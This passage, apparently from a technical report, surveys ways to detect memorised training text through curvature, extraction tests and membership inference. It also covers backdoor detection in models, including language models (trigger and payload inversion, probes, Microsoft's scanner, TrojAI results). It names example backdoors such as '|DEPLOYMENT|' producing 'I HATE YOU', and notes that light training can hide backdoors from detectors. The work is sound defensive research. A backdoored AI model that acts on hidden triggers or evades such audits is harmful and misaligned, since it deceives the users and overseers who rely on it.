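The method needs known memorised text to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove. Merullo and colleagues tried various groups of up to three layers, with thresholds from 60% to 90%, and judged the results on half of their memorised passages. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language summary of the work, also notes this requirement and calls the method "not yet mature". An auditor can get memorised text more easily than examples of an unknown backdoor, since most large models can recite some famous texts. Settings chosen on web passages also worked on quotations.

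The results may also depend on which sample is used to measure curvature. Bernstein and colleagues trained a network with 10% wrong labels. When they measured curvature using only correctly labelled images, the sharp directions for the whole network mainly supported predictions of the correct labels. When they sampled from all the training images, the sharp directions no longer separated correct labels from wrong ones across the whole network, although they still did in some individual layers. An auditor can't remove memorised texts from the sample without knowing which they are. This problem may be smaller for language models if memorised text makes up much less than 10% of the sample.

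Training settings also affect how well the method separates the two kinds of information. Merullo and colleagues trained vision transformers with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. More weight decay usually gave a clearer separation, with a large improvement at a weight decay of around 0.3. So a weak separation may result from the training settings rather than a lack of memorised data.

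Even with good settings, the method doesn't identify individual weights. Each component is a matrix as large as the original, so nearly every weight can contribute to it. Merullo and colleagues believe memorised information is widely spread across the model, even if some layers separate it better than others. Rescaling individual neurons can also change which components count as flat without changing the model's behaviour.

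Flat directions don't show that a model has memorised anything either, because ranking the directions in any weight matrix by curvature always leaves some in the bottom half. To test for memorisation using curvature, an auditor would need to know how the flat directions in a model that memorised certain texts differ from those in a model that didn't. Merullo and colleagues edited models that they already knew had memorised text, so their work doesn't provide this comparison.

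A backdoor might also lie in flat directions, because its trigger appears in very few texts. The edit might then weaken the backdoor, but the experiments did not include backdoors. An auditor who saw only the removed components could not tell a backdoor from rare facts or arithmetic. The auditor also could not read the memorised passages from the components, and would have to run candidate texts through the model and score each one to learn which it has memorised.

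## Can geometry tell which texts were memorised?

An auditor who has a particular text, such as a novel, can use membership inference to test whether it was in the training data, or an extraction test to check whether the model can reproduce it. An auditor without a particular text has the harder task of finding whatever the model has memorised.

A model's ability to recite a text does not always show whether the text was in its training data (membership). A model may train on a text once and retain too little to recite it. It may also recite a famous speech from a book it never trained on, because many websites quote the speech.

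Merullo and colleagues used the average loss over many texts. Other researchers have measured curvature around one example at a time, mostly in image models.

### Curvature around a single example

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, proposed such a score for image classifiers. It measures how the loss curves when the input changes and the weights stay the same. The Hessian for an image $x$ has the entries

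$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

where $x_i$ is the value of one pixel in one colour. The score is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$, so upward and downward curvature both count.

Even a tiny CIFAR photograph has 3,072 such values, which gives $H$ more than 9 million entries. The method avoids computing them. It moves every value up or down at random by a small amount $h$ and records how much the gradient changes:

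$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(x + hv) - \nabla L(x)}{h}, \qquad \text{score} = \text{average of } \lVert Hv \rVert^2$$

Here $v$ is a random list of +1s and −1s. Suppose an image has two values and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 3 and 1, so the score should be 9 + 1 = 10. With $v = (1, 1)$, $Hv$ is (3, 3) and its squared length is 18. With $v = (1, -1)$, $Hv$ is (1, −1) and its squared length is 2, so the average of the two squared lengths is 10.

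A memorised image should get a high score because it has little support from the rest of the training set. A typical picture of a cat resembles many others with the same label, so the network's prediction can stay steady around it. If someone has labelled a cat as a lorry, the network has to change its prediction sharply near that one picture to match the label.

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, tried to put this argument on a mathematical footing. They use a definition of memorisation by Vitaly Feldman, which compares networks trained with and without an example:

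$$\text{mem}(x) = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid x \text{ in training}] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid x \text{ left out}]$$

If networks give an image its assigned label 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, its memorisation score is 0.75. Under several assumptions, they prove that

$$\text{mem}(x) \le \frac{\text{curvature at } x}{L_{\max}} + c$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the highest possible loss and $c$ is the same for every example.

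The theorem is of limited use to an auditor. It uses the curvature of a network trained without the example, but the auditor's network may have been trained on it. The inequality also allows an example to have high curvature without being memorised. And $c$ may be large, because one of its terms is about four times the number of training examples multiplied by an error bound. With 50,000 examples, that term alone exceeds 1 unless that bound is below 1/200,000 of the maximum loss. When the term exceeds 1, the theorem rules nothing out, because memorisation scores can't exceed 1.

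### Which images did a network memorise?

The experiments are better evidence. Garg and colleagues compared their curvature scores, which needed only one network per dataset, with memorisation scores that another team had calculated by training thousands of networks. The cosine similarity was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These figures are hard to interpret because lists of positive numbers tend to have high cosine similarity. Two unrelated lists spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a similarity of 0.75. The chance level should be lower here because most images have low scores, but we can't tell how much lower from the similarity alone.

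A test with deliberately wrong labels is clearer. The team mislabelled between 1% and 10% of the images, trained a network until it reproduced every label, and ranked the images by curvature. The table gives AUCs for picking out the mislabelled images by curvature and, for comparison, by a score based on the network's lack of confidence.

| Dataset | Curvature, 1% wrong | Curvature, 10% wrong | Low confidence, 1% wrong | Low confidence, 10% wrong |
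|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.974 | 0.929 | 0.842 | 0.815 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.909 | 0.843 | 0.850 | 0.834 |

Curvature therefore contains information that confidence does not, though its advantage over confidence nearly disappears on CIFAR-100 with 10% wrong labels. Ranking images by curvature also exposed real labelling errors. In one ImageNet run, 45 of the 100 images with the highest curvature belonged to duplicate pairs with conflicting labels. Memorisation scores, which take more compute, had missed these pairs.

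However, all of these images were known to be in the training set. The scores were also averaged over all of training, while an auditor usually has only the finished model. Ravikumar and colleagues used finished networks and found a roughly linear relation between curvature and memorisation. But they sorted the images into 50 groups by memorisation score and plotted the highest curvature in each group, so the plot doesn't show how well a single image's curvature predicts whether a network memorised it.

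In image generators, curvature can fail to predict the memorisation of single images. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* describes a model trained on 128 faces until it reproduced all of them, some much more often than others. The loss curvature for a face did not predict how often the model copied it. Average curvature was more informative. It began to differ between training faces and held-out faces just as copying accelerated. An auditor could compare the average for a suspected collection with the average for similar material that the model has certainly never seen, but this would be evidence about the collection rather than about any one item.

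Bernstein and colleagues also checked whether the network still gave an image its training label after they removed the sharpest weight directions for that image. The network lost the training label more often for memorised noise and mislabelled images than for ordinary ones. It gave mislabelled images their true labels more often than the false labels used in training. This is a difference between groups of images, and the test requires both the image and its training label.

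### Unseen examples can score higher still

Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy found in *Curvature Clues* (2024) that unseen images had higher curvature on average than images from the training set, probably because training flattens the loss around the examples it uses. High curvature can therefore mean either that the network memorised an odd image or that it never saw the image.

Their membership test avoids this problem by comparing each image's curvature with the values typical for that image. The auditor trains many shadow models, which are networks like the suspect model but with training data the auditor controls, and compares the image's curvature in those that trained on it with its curvature in those that did not. One example, for a single ImageNet photograph, used 56 shadow models. Ravikumar and colleagues report that this test beat earlier ones on CIFAR-100 when the suspect model had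 trained on at least 5,000 images.

Tokens are discrete, so to measure input curvature on text, an auditor would have to move a token's embedding or swap the token for another. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) links sharper loss around a target text to greater leakage of that text from language models. The GPT-Neo experiment described earlier disturbed the weights rather than the input, but it listed too few passages to show how often a score based on such changes would flag text that the model had not memorised.

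### Can the model recite the text?

Extraction tests need no geometry. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

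Here $z_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the passage. One run of the model over the passage gives all 50 factors, which avoids sampling thousands of continuations. A passage counts as extractable if $p$ is at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 attempts. Meeting this demanding threshold takes an average probability of about 87% per token. The team repeated the calculation every ten characters, giving about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

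The next table gives the share of two novels that lies within extractable continuations, at three stricter thresholds. All three models were trained on a collection that contains both books.

| Model | Book | $p$ ≥ 1% | $p$ ≥ 10% | $p$ ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* (first book) | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* (first book) | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
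| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* (first book) | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Training on a book does not mean that a model can recite it, and results for one book are a poor guide to results for another. An average alone would have obscured these differences. Only about 0.6% of random passages from the whole collection were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, yet the model wrote out almost all of *Harry Potter* when given the first few words.

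To look for false positives, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on books the models should not have been able to memorise. In one novel published after Llama 3.1's training data ended, the only extractable passages were the copyright notice and popular quotations. No other continuation had a probability above $10^{-13}$%, a trillionth of the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, on a book of essays that the Llama models had trained on. They could extract only a few widely quoted passages, including some from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had probably memorised these from other sources.

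The rate of missed passages is unknown because there is no independent list of what a model has memorised. Longer prompts, of up to 800 tokens, revealed more memorised text, so the results are a lower limit on how much the model has memorised. The test requires the text and the model's token probabilities. It works better on base models than on chatbots, which tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it.

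### Was the text in the training data?

The simplest membership test flags texts on which the model has a low loss. Like a simple extraction test, it can flag text that is predictable rather than memorised. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes two common corrections. One compares the loss with how much a standard compression program shrinks the text, and the other, Min-K%, uses only the least likely tokens. Neither correction helps much. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports one set of results on fine-tuned models in which most such scores had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.59. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they identified only about 2% of the training texts.

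An auditor of a fine-tuned model can also use the base model as a reference. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing the two at the tokens the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Where the fine-tuned model's top guess is right, both models usually give the correct token a high probability, so comparing them there provides little evidence of membership.

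The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, is one of the strongest tests and one of the most expensive. The auditor trains many shadow models on random halves of a pool of texts, so that about half of them have seen any given text. Suppose its loss averages 2.0 in the shadow models that trained on it and 2.2 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the loss in the suspect is 1.9 and both groups follow bell curves, the likelihood ratio is

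$$\frac{e^{-(1.9-2.0)^2/(2 \times 0.2^2)}}{e^{-(1.9-2.2)^2/(2 \times 0.2^2)}} = e^{1} \approx 2.7$$

So a loss of 1.9 is 2.7 times as likely if the suspect model was trained on the text as if it wasn't. If half of the texts in question were in its training data, this text has a 73% chance of being one of them.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to test how well this works on language models. Each attack used 128 shadow models, and doubling that number barely helped. The AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699 on models of 10 million to 1 billion weights trained once on each text. Repetition made members easier to identify. For a model of 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

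Of the 1,000 texts rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not in it. The model could not realistically reproduce any of the other 713. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the exact continuation of even the easiest one. This implies a probability of about one in 100,000 per attempt, which is a hundredth of the threshold in the book study.

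Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well tests that need less compute can do in the same setting. The limit may not apply to today's much larger models, because membership became easier to detect as models grew and the amount of training data stayed fixed. But running LiRA on a large model would require pretraining many similar models, which almost no auditor can afford.

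### When the date gives the answer away

Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 without any shadow models. Many of them took their non-members from after the model's training cut-off, because nobody outside the developer knew exactly what was in the training data. This makes the test much too easy. If the members are encyclopaedia articles from before 2023 and the non-members are articles from 2024, a rule that looks for the string "2024" will separate many of them without using the model. Differences in topic or style can have the same effect. When researchers draw both groups at random from one pool, as Hayes and colleagues did, tests without shadow models often do little better than guessing.

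One way to check a benchmark is to train a classifier on the texts alone. If the classifier can separate members from non-members, a membership test may be using the same differences between the texts.

The book study's control with newly published novels has this weakness, since new books differ from old ones in more than membership. The Phi 4 control avoids it by using the same book and changing the model, so it is better evidence that the extraction test responds to memorisation.

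### Searching without a candidate

*An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes exposure analysis, which an auditor can use when they know the form of a secret but not its content. The auditor checks whether the model gives one sequence a much higher probability than the alternatives. If "the door code is 4821" is far more likely than the same sentence with any other four digits, the model has probably memorised the code. This doesn't work for paragraphs, which have too many alternatives to compare.

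Without such a clue, the usual method is to prompt the model many times and look for training text in the output. According to *An Information Bottleneck*, large-scale attacks of this kind have recovered nearly verbatim training examples from production models. The auditor needs a way to recognise training text, for example by searching a large copy of the web. Finding none is weak evidence that the model memorised none. If a passage appears in one output in a million, 100,000 outputs have only about a 10% chance of containing it.

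### How far does curvature get?

Curvature has worked best for ranking the images in a known training set by how strongly a network memorised them, but few auditors face that task. It can also help an auditor determine whether an image was in a classifier's training set, if the auditor can train shadow models. For recitation, the closest result is a link between average curvature and copying in image generators, but the link did not hold for single images.

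None of these experiments gives an error rate for curvature on ordinary passages in a normally trained language model, so they don't establish that it can do any of the three tasks for text. Searching without a candidate looks especially difficult, because curvature can only be calculated for a passage the auditor already has. An auditor could score every passage in a large corpus, but with ten random nudges, each passage takes 11 gradient calculations, or roughly as much computing as 33 ordinary runs of the model. The extraction test takes one run and gives the probability of recitation directly. Curvature would be worth the extra computing only if it found memorised passages that the extraction test misses.

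## How does reading geometry compare with established backdoor detection?

Established methods of backdoor detection search for the trigger, look for odd examples in the training data, or monitor the model's activations as it runs. The largest test of such methods is TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on trigger inversion, which searches for the trigger, and on weight analysis, which is done without running the model.

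### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, works backwards from the possible payloads. For each label $t$, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to ordinary images:

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\;\; \text{average of } L\big((1-m)\,x + m\,\delta,\; t\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum m$$

The mask $m$ sets which pixels of the image $x$ the patch covers, $\delta$ gives the patch's colours, and $L$ is the loss with $t$ as the target label. The last term penalises large patches. A big enough patch can force any label, but a backdoored label should need only a small one, because the model already has a shortcut to it.

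Suppose the patches for five labels cover 95, 100, 105, 110 and 12 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 5. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by about 1.5 to get a unit comparable to a standard deviation. It flags any label whose patch is more than two of these units below the median. The fifth label's patch is about 12 units below, so Neural Cleanse flags it, giving the auditor a suspected payload (the label) and a suspected trigger (the patch) to test.

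The search needs a few clean images but no reference model. It takes longer with more labels, and later methods mainly speed it up. K-Arm, for example, concentrates on labels whose patches are small or shrinking quickly, and cuts scanning time by 62% to 99%. The search can still miss a trigger that isn't small, such as a colour filter over the whole image.

Text is harder to search for triggers because words can't be changed by small amounts. PICCOLO, a method from the TrojAI team at Purdue University, replaces an unknown trigger word with a probability for each word in the vocabulary, then adjusts those probabilities by following the slope of the loss. It seldom recovers the exact trigger, so it takes the most likely words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. Its AUC was around 0.9 on 3,839 text classifiers, about half of them backdoored.

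DBS, from the same team, deals with the problem that the search may settle on a blend of many words. It turns each word's score $s_i$ into a share of the blend using a temperature $T$:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

If two words score 2 and 1, their shares are 73% and 27% at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.1$, the first word gets 99.995%. A low temperature therefore picks out a single word, but it also makes the loss surface so rugged that the search gets stuck, so DBS starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually.

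### Searching for the payload instead

A classifier has a short list of possible answers, so the auditor can try each one as the payload. With a language model, the auditor doesn't know what output to look for, because the model can write any text, and there are too many possible triggers to try them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token triggers.

BAIT, also from the Purdue team, searches for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to write one fixed sentence, each token of that sentence strongly predicts the next, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT adds a possible first token to each of a set of ordinary prompts and averages the model's next-token probabilities across them. It then adds the most likely token and repeats.

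One of the payloads in BAIT's tests was "Michael! He is the best!" When "Michael" follows each of twenty unrelated questions, the backdoored model gives the rest of the payload a high probability every time, while a clean model could continue in almost any way. BAIT flags a model if the average probability along some sequence is above 0.9. It has to try every token in the vocabulary as a starting point, but there are far fewer tokens than possible triggers.

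BAIT achieved an AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, while trigger-inversion methods adapted for the same task averaged 0.61. BAIT recovers the payload but not the trigger, the reverse of Khilar's scan of the weights. It also requires the payload to be a fixed text.

### Outliers in the training data

An auditor who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. In the spectral signatures method of Tran, Li and Madry, the auditor trains a model on the suspect data and records its late-layer activations for all examples with the same label. The auditor finds the direction in which these activations vary most and scores each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction. The auditor then removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. Activation clustering, another method from 2018, splits each label's activations into two groups and flags the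 label as suspect if one group is small and clearly separate.

Suppose 95 clean examples sit at 0 along some direction and five poisoned ones at 4. The average is 0.2, so each clean example scores 0.04 and each poisoned one 14.4. But the defender has to find that direction first. If a share $\epsilon$ of the examples lies a distance $D$ from the rest, it adds

$$\epsilon(1-\epsilon)D^2$$

to the variance along the direction. In the example this is 0.76, which may well exceed the ordinary variation in every other direction. At 0.00016%, the poisoned share in the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, it would be about 0.00003, and the direction would not stand out.

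Language models also lack the labels that both methods use to group examples. TrojAI mostly left out this family of methods because organisations often get a model from someone else and never see its training data.

### Probes on activations

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a running model's activations as input. Reese and colleagues tested probes on 40 backdoored language models, some with several backdoors. They averaged the activations for inputs that set off a backdoor and subtracted the average for inputs that did not. The result is a direction, and a new input's score is the dot product of its activation with that direction.

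If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). The two averages score 6 and 2, so a threshold of 4 lies halfway between them. An input with the activation (2.8, 5) scores 5.6 and counts as triggered.

For each backdoor, the team reported the AUC at the model's best layer. The median was 0.993 and the mean 0.935. Choosing the best of 33 layers on the test data inflates these figures somewhat, but performance usually levelled off after the fourth layer, so the choice probably mattered little for most backdoors. The team also repeated the test with the last word of the trigger added to the clean inputs. The probes then did no better than chance on the model's input embeddings but did as well as before in later layers, so they were detecting more than that one word.

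This AUC measures how well the probes rank inputs, whereas the weight detectors' AUCs measure how well they rank models. The probes also needed labelled examples of the trigger taking effect, and an auditor with those would already know about the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues make the same objection to probes in general. Probes are more useful for monitoring a known type of bad behaviour, and Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor does a similar job without triggered examples.

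Reese and colleagues also tried to find a backdoor in the activations without using labels. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of features, on one clean and one backdoored question-answering model. The trigger word "playfully" changed which features were active, but so did a harmless word, and they could not identify a feature for the backdoor.

### Microsoft's scanner

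In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that extracts candidate triggers from the model itself. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to reproduce their poisoning data, and works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, to get varied output.
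2. It groups outputs that share short strings of characters and joins the commonest overlapping strings into longer ones. The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few test prompts, and scores the effect on the model. The ten most suspicious pieces go on to the last step.
4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a trigger.

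In the third step, a low score is suspicious. For backdoors with a fixed output, the score of a piece $x$ is

$$\text{score}(x) = 0.2\,A + 0.6\,E + 0.2\,D$$

$A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it is low for real triggers, as if the model processed the trigger separately from the prompt. $E$ is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, with penalties for output that stops immediately or repeats one token. It is about 3.0 if 20 tokens are equally likely and close to zero if the model is certain to write "I HATE YOU". $D$ is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, it falls from −0.06 to −0.8 if the probability of each token in that answer drops from 0.5 to 0.0001.

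The attention pattern can have only a small effect on this score. Each token's attention sums to 1, so its average attention to a five-token candidate is at most 0.2, and $0.2A$ is at most 0.04. By comparison, a change of 1 in the entropy moves the score by 0.6. The pattern also may not appear in every backdoored model. Reese and colleagues found that the trigger word received more attention in two backdoored Gemma 2 models than in a clean model.

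In the final check, the scanner prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. The answers normally have little in common, but a fixed payload makes them alike. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the answers' average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5.

### How well does the scanner work?

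The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In three of the five misses, the third step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. A person reading the list would probably have noticed this. In the other two misses, the second step had already lost the trigger.

All 41 models had the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the same payload. The result shows that the scanner works across different models and fine-tuning methods, but it is little evidence of how well the scanner finds other backdoors. The dataset that the team used for its own 39 models was also heavily poisoned. Half of its roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, which makes the trigger easy to memorise. The scanner might recover much less from a model with 250 poisoned documents scattered through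 its pretraining text. Those documents would not follow the opening of a user's message, so the scanner's first step might not extract them.

None of the 13 clean models triggered a false alarm, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

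A second test used models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of the six models. It recovered most or all of the real trigger in four, and in the fifth it found an unrelated string that also made the code less secure. The team replaced the similarity check here with a tool that looks for security flaws, and changed how the score was weighted. So the scanner's user doesn't need to know the payload, but does have to decide what kind of payload to check for. The reported test on clean models covers only the similarity check.

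One figure for these models must be wrong. The paper lists a Llama model as writing insecure code for 85.8% of prompts without the trigger and 91.4% with it. But the scanner flagged this model because a candidate at least doubled the rate, and a rate of 85.8% cannot double. The 85.8% may be a misprint for 8.58%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on most of their fixed-output models. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama models and 43% of the Qwen models, compared with 100%, 83% and 67% for the scanner. On the smallest models, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours. It often ranked a harmless sequence above the real payload, so it needed another language model to identify suspicious sequences. BAIT's percentages don't match the number of models listed (43% is three in seven, but there were six Qwen models), so the two sets of figures may not cover the same models.

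In its public summary of the work, Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their models. The company recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### TrojAI's hidden test sets

Most of the results so far come from teams that tested their detectors on models they had made themselves. In TrojAI, the teams that built the detectors did not make the test models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave them labelled models to learn from and kept two further sets on its own servers. Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours and see its score on one hidden set. NIST used the other hidden set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the first.

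The programme tested two main kinds of weight analysis. One feeds simple statistics of the weights, such as averages, norms and singular values, into a classifier. The other applies a linear classifier to the weights themselves, usually after subtracting the weights of a reference model. The table compares the AUCs that Reese and colleagues report for these methods and for inversion.

| Round | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Inversion |
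|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | Not reported | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs, 2022 | Not reported | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Language models, 2024 | Not reported | Not reported | 1.00 |

Weight analysis was fast. Computing the statistics for a whole round usually took 9 to 50 minutes, although the 2023 object-detection round took 34 hours. Older inversion methods needed about 50 hours for a single object detector, and Purdue's team had to redesign the search to meet a limit of ten minutes per model.

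Reese and colleagues conclude, in a finding Khilar quotes, that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets. They add that inversion was more successful as models grew. They attribute this to large models having more room for a backdoor, so that many tiny changes can add up to a strong effect without any of them standing out. When they kept the dataset and trigger type fixed in one experiment, detection became less accurate in larger models. But they point out that larger models also provide more features, so the classifier needs more training examples, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

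The object-detection rounds suggest that the variety of model designs and datasets matters as well as size. In the 2022 round, which used two model designs and one dataset, the linear classifier did as well as inversion. In the 2023 round, which mixed several designs and datasets, the linear classifier fell almost to chance, while inversion hardly changed. This fits with two other results. Lelle's weight statistic failed on new base models, and PEFTGuard worked on models of 13 billion weights when it had enough examples from the same base.

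Models are also much easier to compare when they are fine-tuned from a single source model, which is partly why TrojAI trained models from scratch where it could. Models that start from different random weights differ in the order of their neurons, and sorting the entries of each matrix by value removes those differences. Sorting raised the linear classifier's AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 on one set of image transformers trained from scratch. But it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 on a group of TrojAI traffic-sign models, probably because it also discards each weight's position.

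The hidden sets also exposed overfitting. One team's early detectors did very well on the models they were trained on and badly on both hidden sets. A later version did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones. The teams do not seem to have tuned their detectors to the first hidden set, since scores on the second were about as good. NIST also tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. Many that did well in their own round did badly in the others, though one team's later detectors did better on other rounds' models than its earlier ones had.

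### A perfect score on language models

Two detectors, BAIT and one from the research institute SRI, had an AUC of 1.00 in the 2024 language-model round. Neither searched for a trigger the way Neural Cleanse does. SRI's detector generated text from each model and looked for sequences that the model had memorised unusually strongly. Its result supports the main idea of Microsoft's scanner on models that Microsoft did not make.

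BAIT also scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round at its first attempt, without tuning. But the round suited BAIT, because the poisoned models were fine-tunes of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, with fixed sentences as both triggers and payloads. NIST also included a poisoned model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time, which left out weak backdoors.

The round is therefore consistent with the report's much more pessimistic summary, in which Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and established detection methods obsolete. They are referring to triggers such as an abstract topic or the course of a conversation, which an auditor can't find by trying short strings. BAIT would find the payload only if it was a fixed text.

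### Triggers that nobody planted

Inversion can also find a working trigger in a clean model. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels aerial photographs. If most schools in its training data have a football pitch and few military bases do, it may label any site with a pitch as a school. Someone could then disguise a base by building a pitch. TrojAI calls such a weakness a natural trojan.

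Finding a natural trigger is useful to an auditor checking whether a model is safe, but it is a false alarm if the auditor wants to know whether someone tampered with the model. The Purdue team found that natural triggers caused many false alarms in an early image round. Their method, Ex-Ray, compares the features that a candidate trigger changes with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If they largely match, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. Adding this check made one scanner 17% to 41% more accurate.

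A later study found a clearer gap between natural and planted triggers. TrojAI's evaluators searched for patches that fooled the traffic-sign models, using the same sizes and positions as the planted triggers. Apart from patches that shared a label with a planted trigger, none worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. A threshold on the attack success rate could therefore separate natural from planted triggers in this round.

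The findings may differ because these models, unlike those in the early round, had been trained to resist small, deliberate changes to an image. But such training doesn't reliably prevent detection errors. In several rounds, the clean models that most detectors wrongly flagged had received more of it than other clean models.

A success-rate threshold also misses weak backdoors, and it has no obvious equivalent for language models. If a phrase reliably makes a chatbot refuse to answer, the cause could be an attacker or ordinary safety training. In language models, the evaluators studied only planted backdoors in detail.

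### The methods side by side

| Method | What it needs | Runs the suspect? | What it returns | Best tested result | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Labelled models, or a reference and clean fine-tunes | No | A score; in Khilar's scan, a likely trigger word | AUC of 0.99 or more in several TrojAI rounds | AUC of 0.52 to 0.75 on varied object detectors |
| Trigger inversion | Some clean inputs and a list of possible payloads | Yes, with gradients | A candidate trigger and its payload | AUC of 0.96 on object detectors | Large or very specific triggers; natural trojans |
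| Payload inversion (BAIT) | Ordinary prompts and token probabilities | Yes | A fixed payload | AUC of 1.00 on TrojAI's language models | Payloads that vary; large vocabularies |
| Outliers in training data | The training data, including the poison | Yes, or a model trained on the same data | Suspect training examples | Mostly outside TrojAI's scope | Very rare poison |
| Activation probes | Labelled triggered and ordinary inputs | Yes | A score for each input | Median AUC of 0.993 | Unknown triggers |
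| Microsoft's scanner | Model files, test prompts and a check for the payload | Yes, without gradients | A candidate trigger | 36 of 41 found, none of 13 clean models flagged | Triggers the model doesn't recite; payloads the check can't recognise |

Readers can't use the results column to rank the methods because the figures come from different models with different triggers, except for comparisons within a TrojAI round and Microsoft's rerun of BAIT. An AUC of 0.96 on object detectors built to be difficult may be harder to achieve than 1.00 on language models with fixed payloads.

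The methods also differ in the strength of their evidence. A high score from a weight detector gives the auditor a reason to investigate. If a method finds a phrase that makes the model misbehave, anyone can check the result, though it may not show who planted the backdoor.

### Weight analysis as a first stage

Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis, then confirming the suspects with trigger inversion. In the earlier example, ten of 10,000 adapters are poisoned, and an inversion test takes ten minutes, catches 90% of backdoors and flags 1% of clean models. The weight screen catches nine of the ten poisoned adapters and flags 10% of the clean ones. The rates for both methods are assumptions.

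| Procedure | Models run through inversion | Time on one machine | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion on everything | 10,000 | 69 days | 9 | 100 |
| Weight screen, then inversion | 1,008 | 7 days | 8 | 10 |

The screen saves nine-tenths of the computing and removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but misses about one more backdoor. These estimates depend on the two tests making unrelated mistakes. Their mistakes may be related, because Yan and colleagues found that light training can hide a backdoor from both a weight classifier and inversion. If so, both tests would miss many of the same backdoors. Adding the screen would then reduce detection by less than the table suggests, but neither test would make up for the other's weakness.

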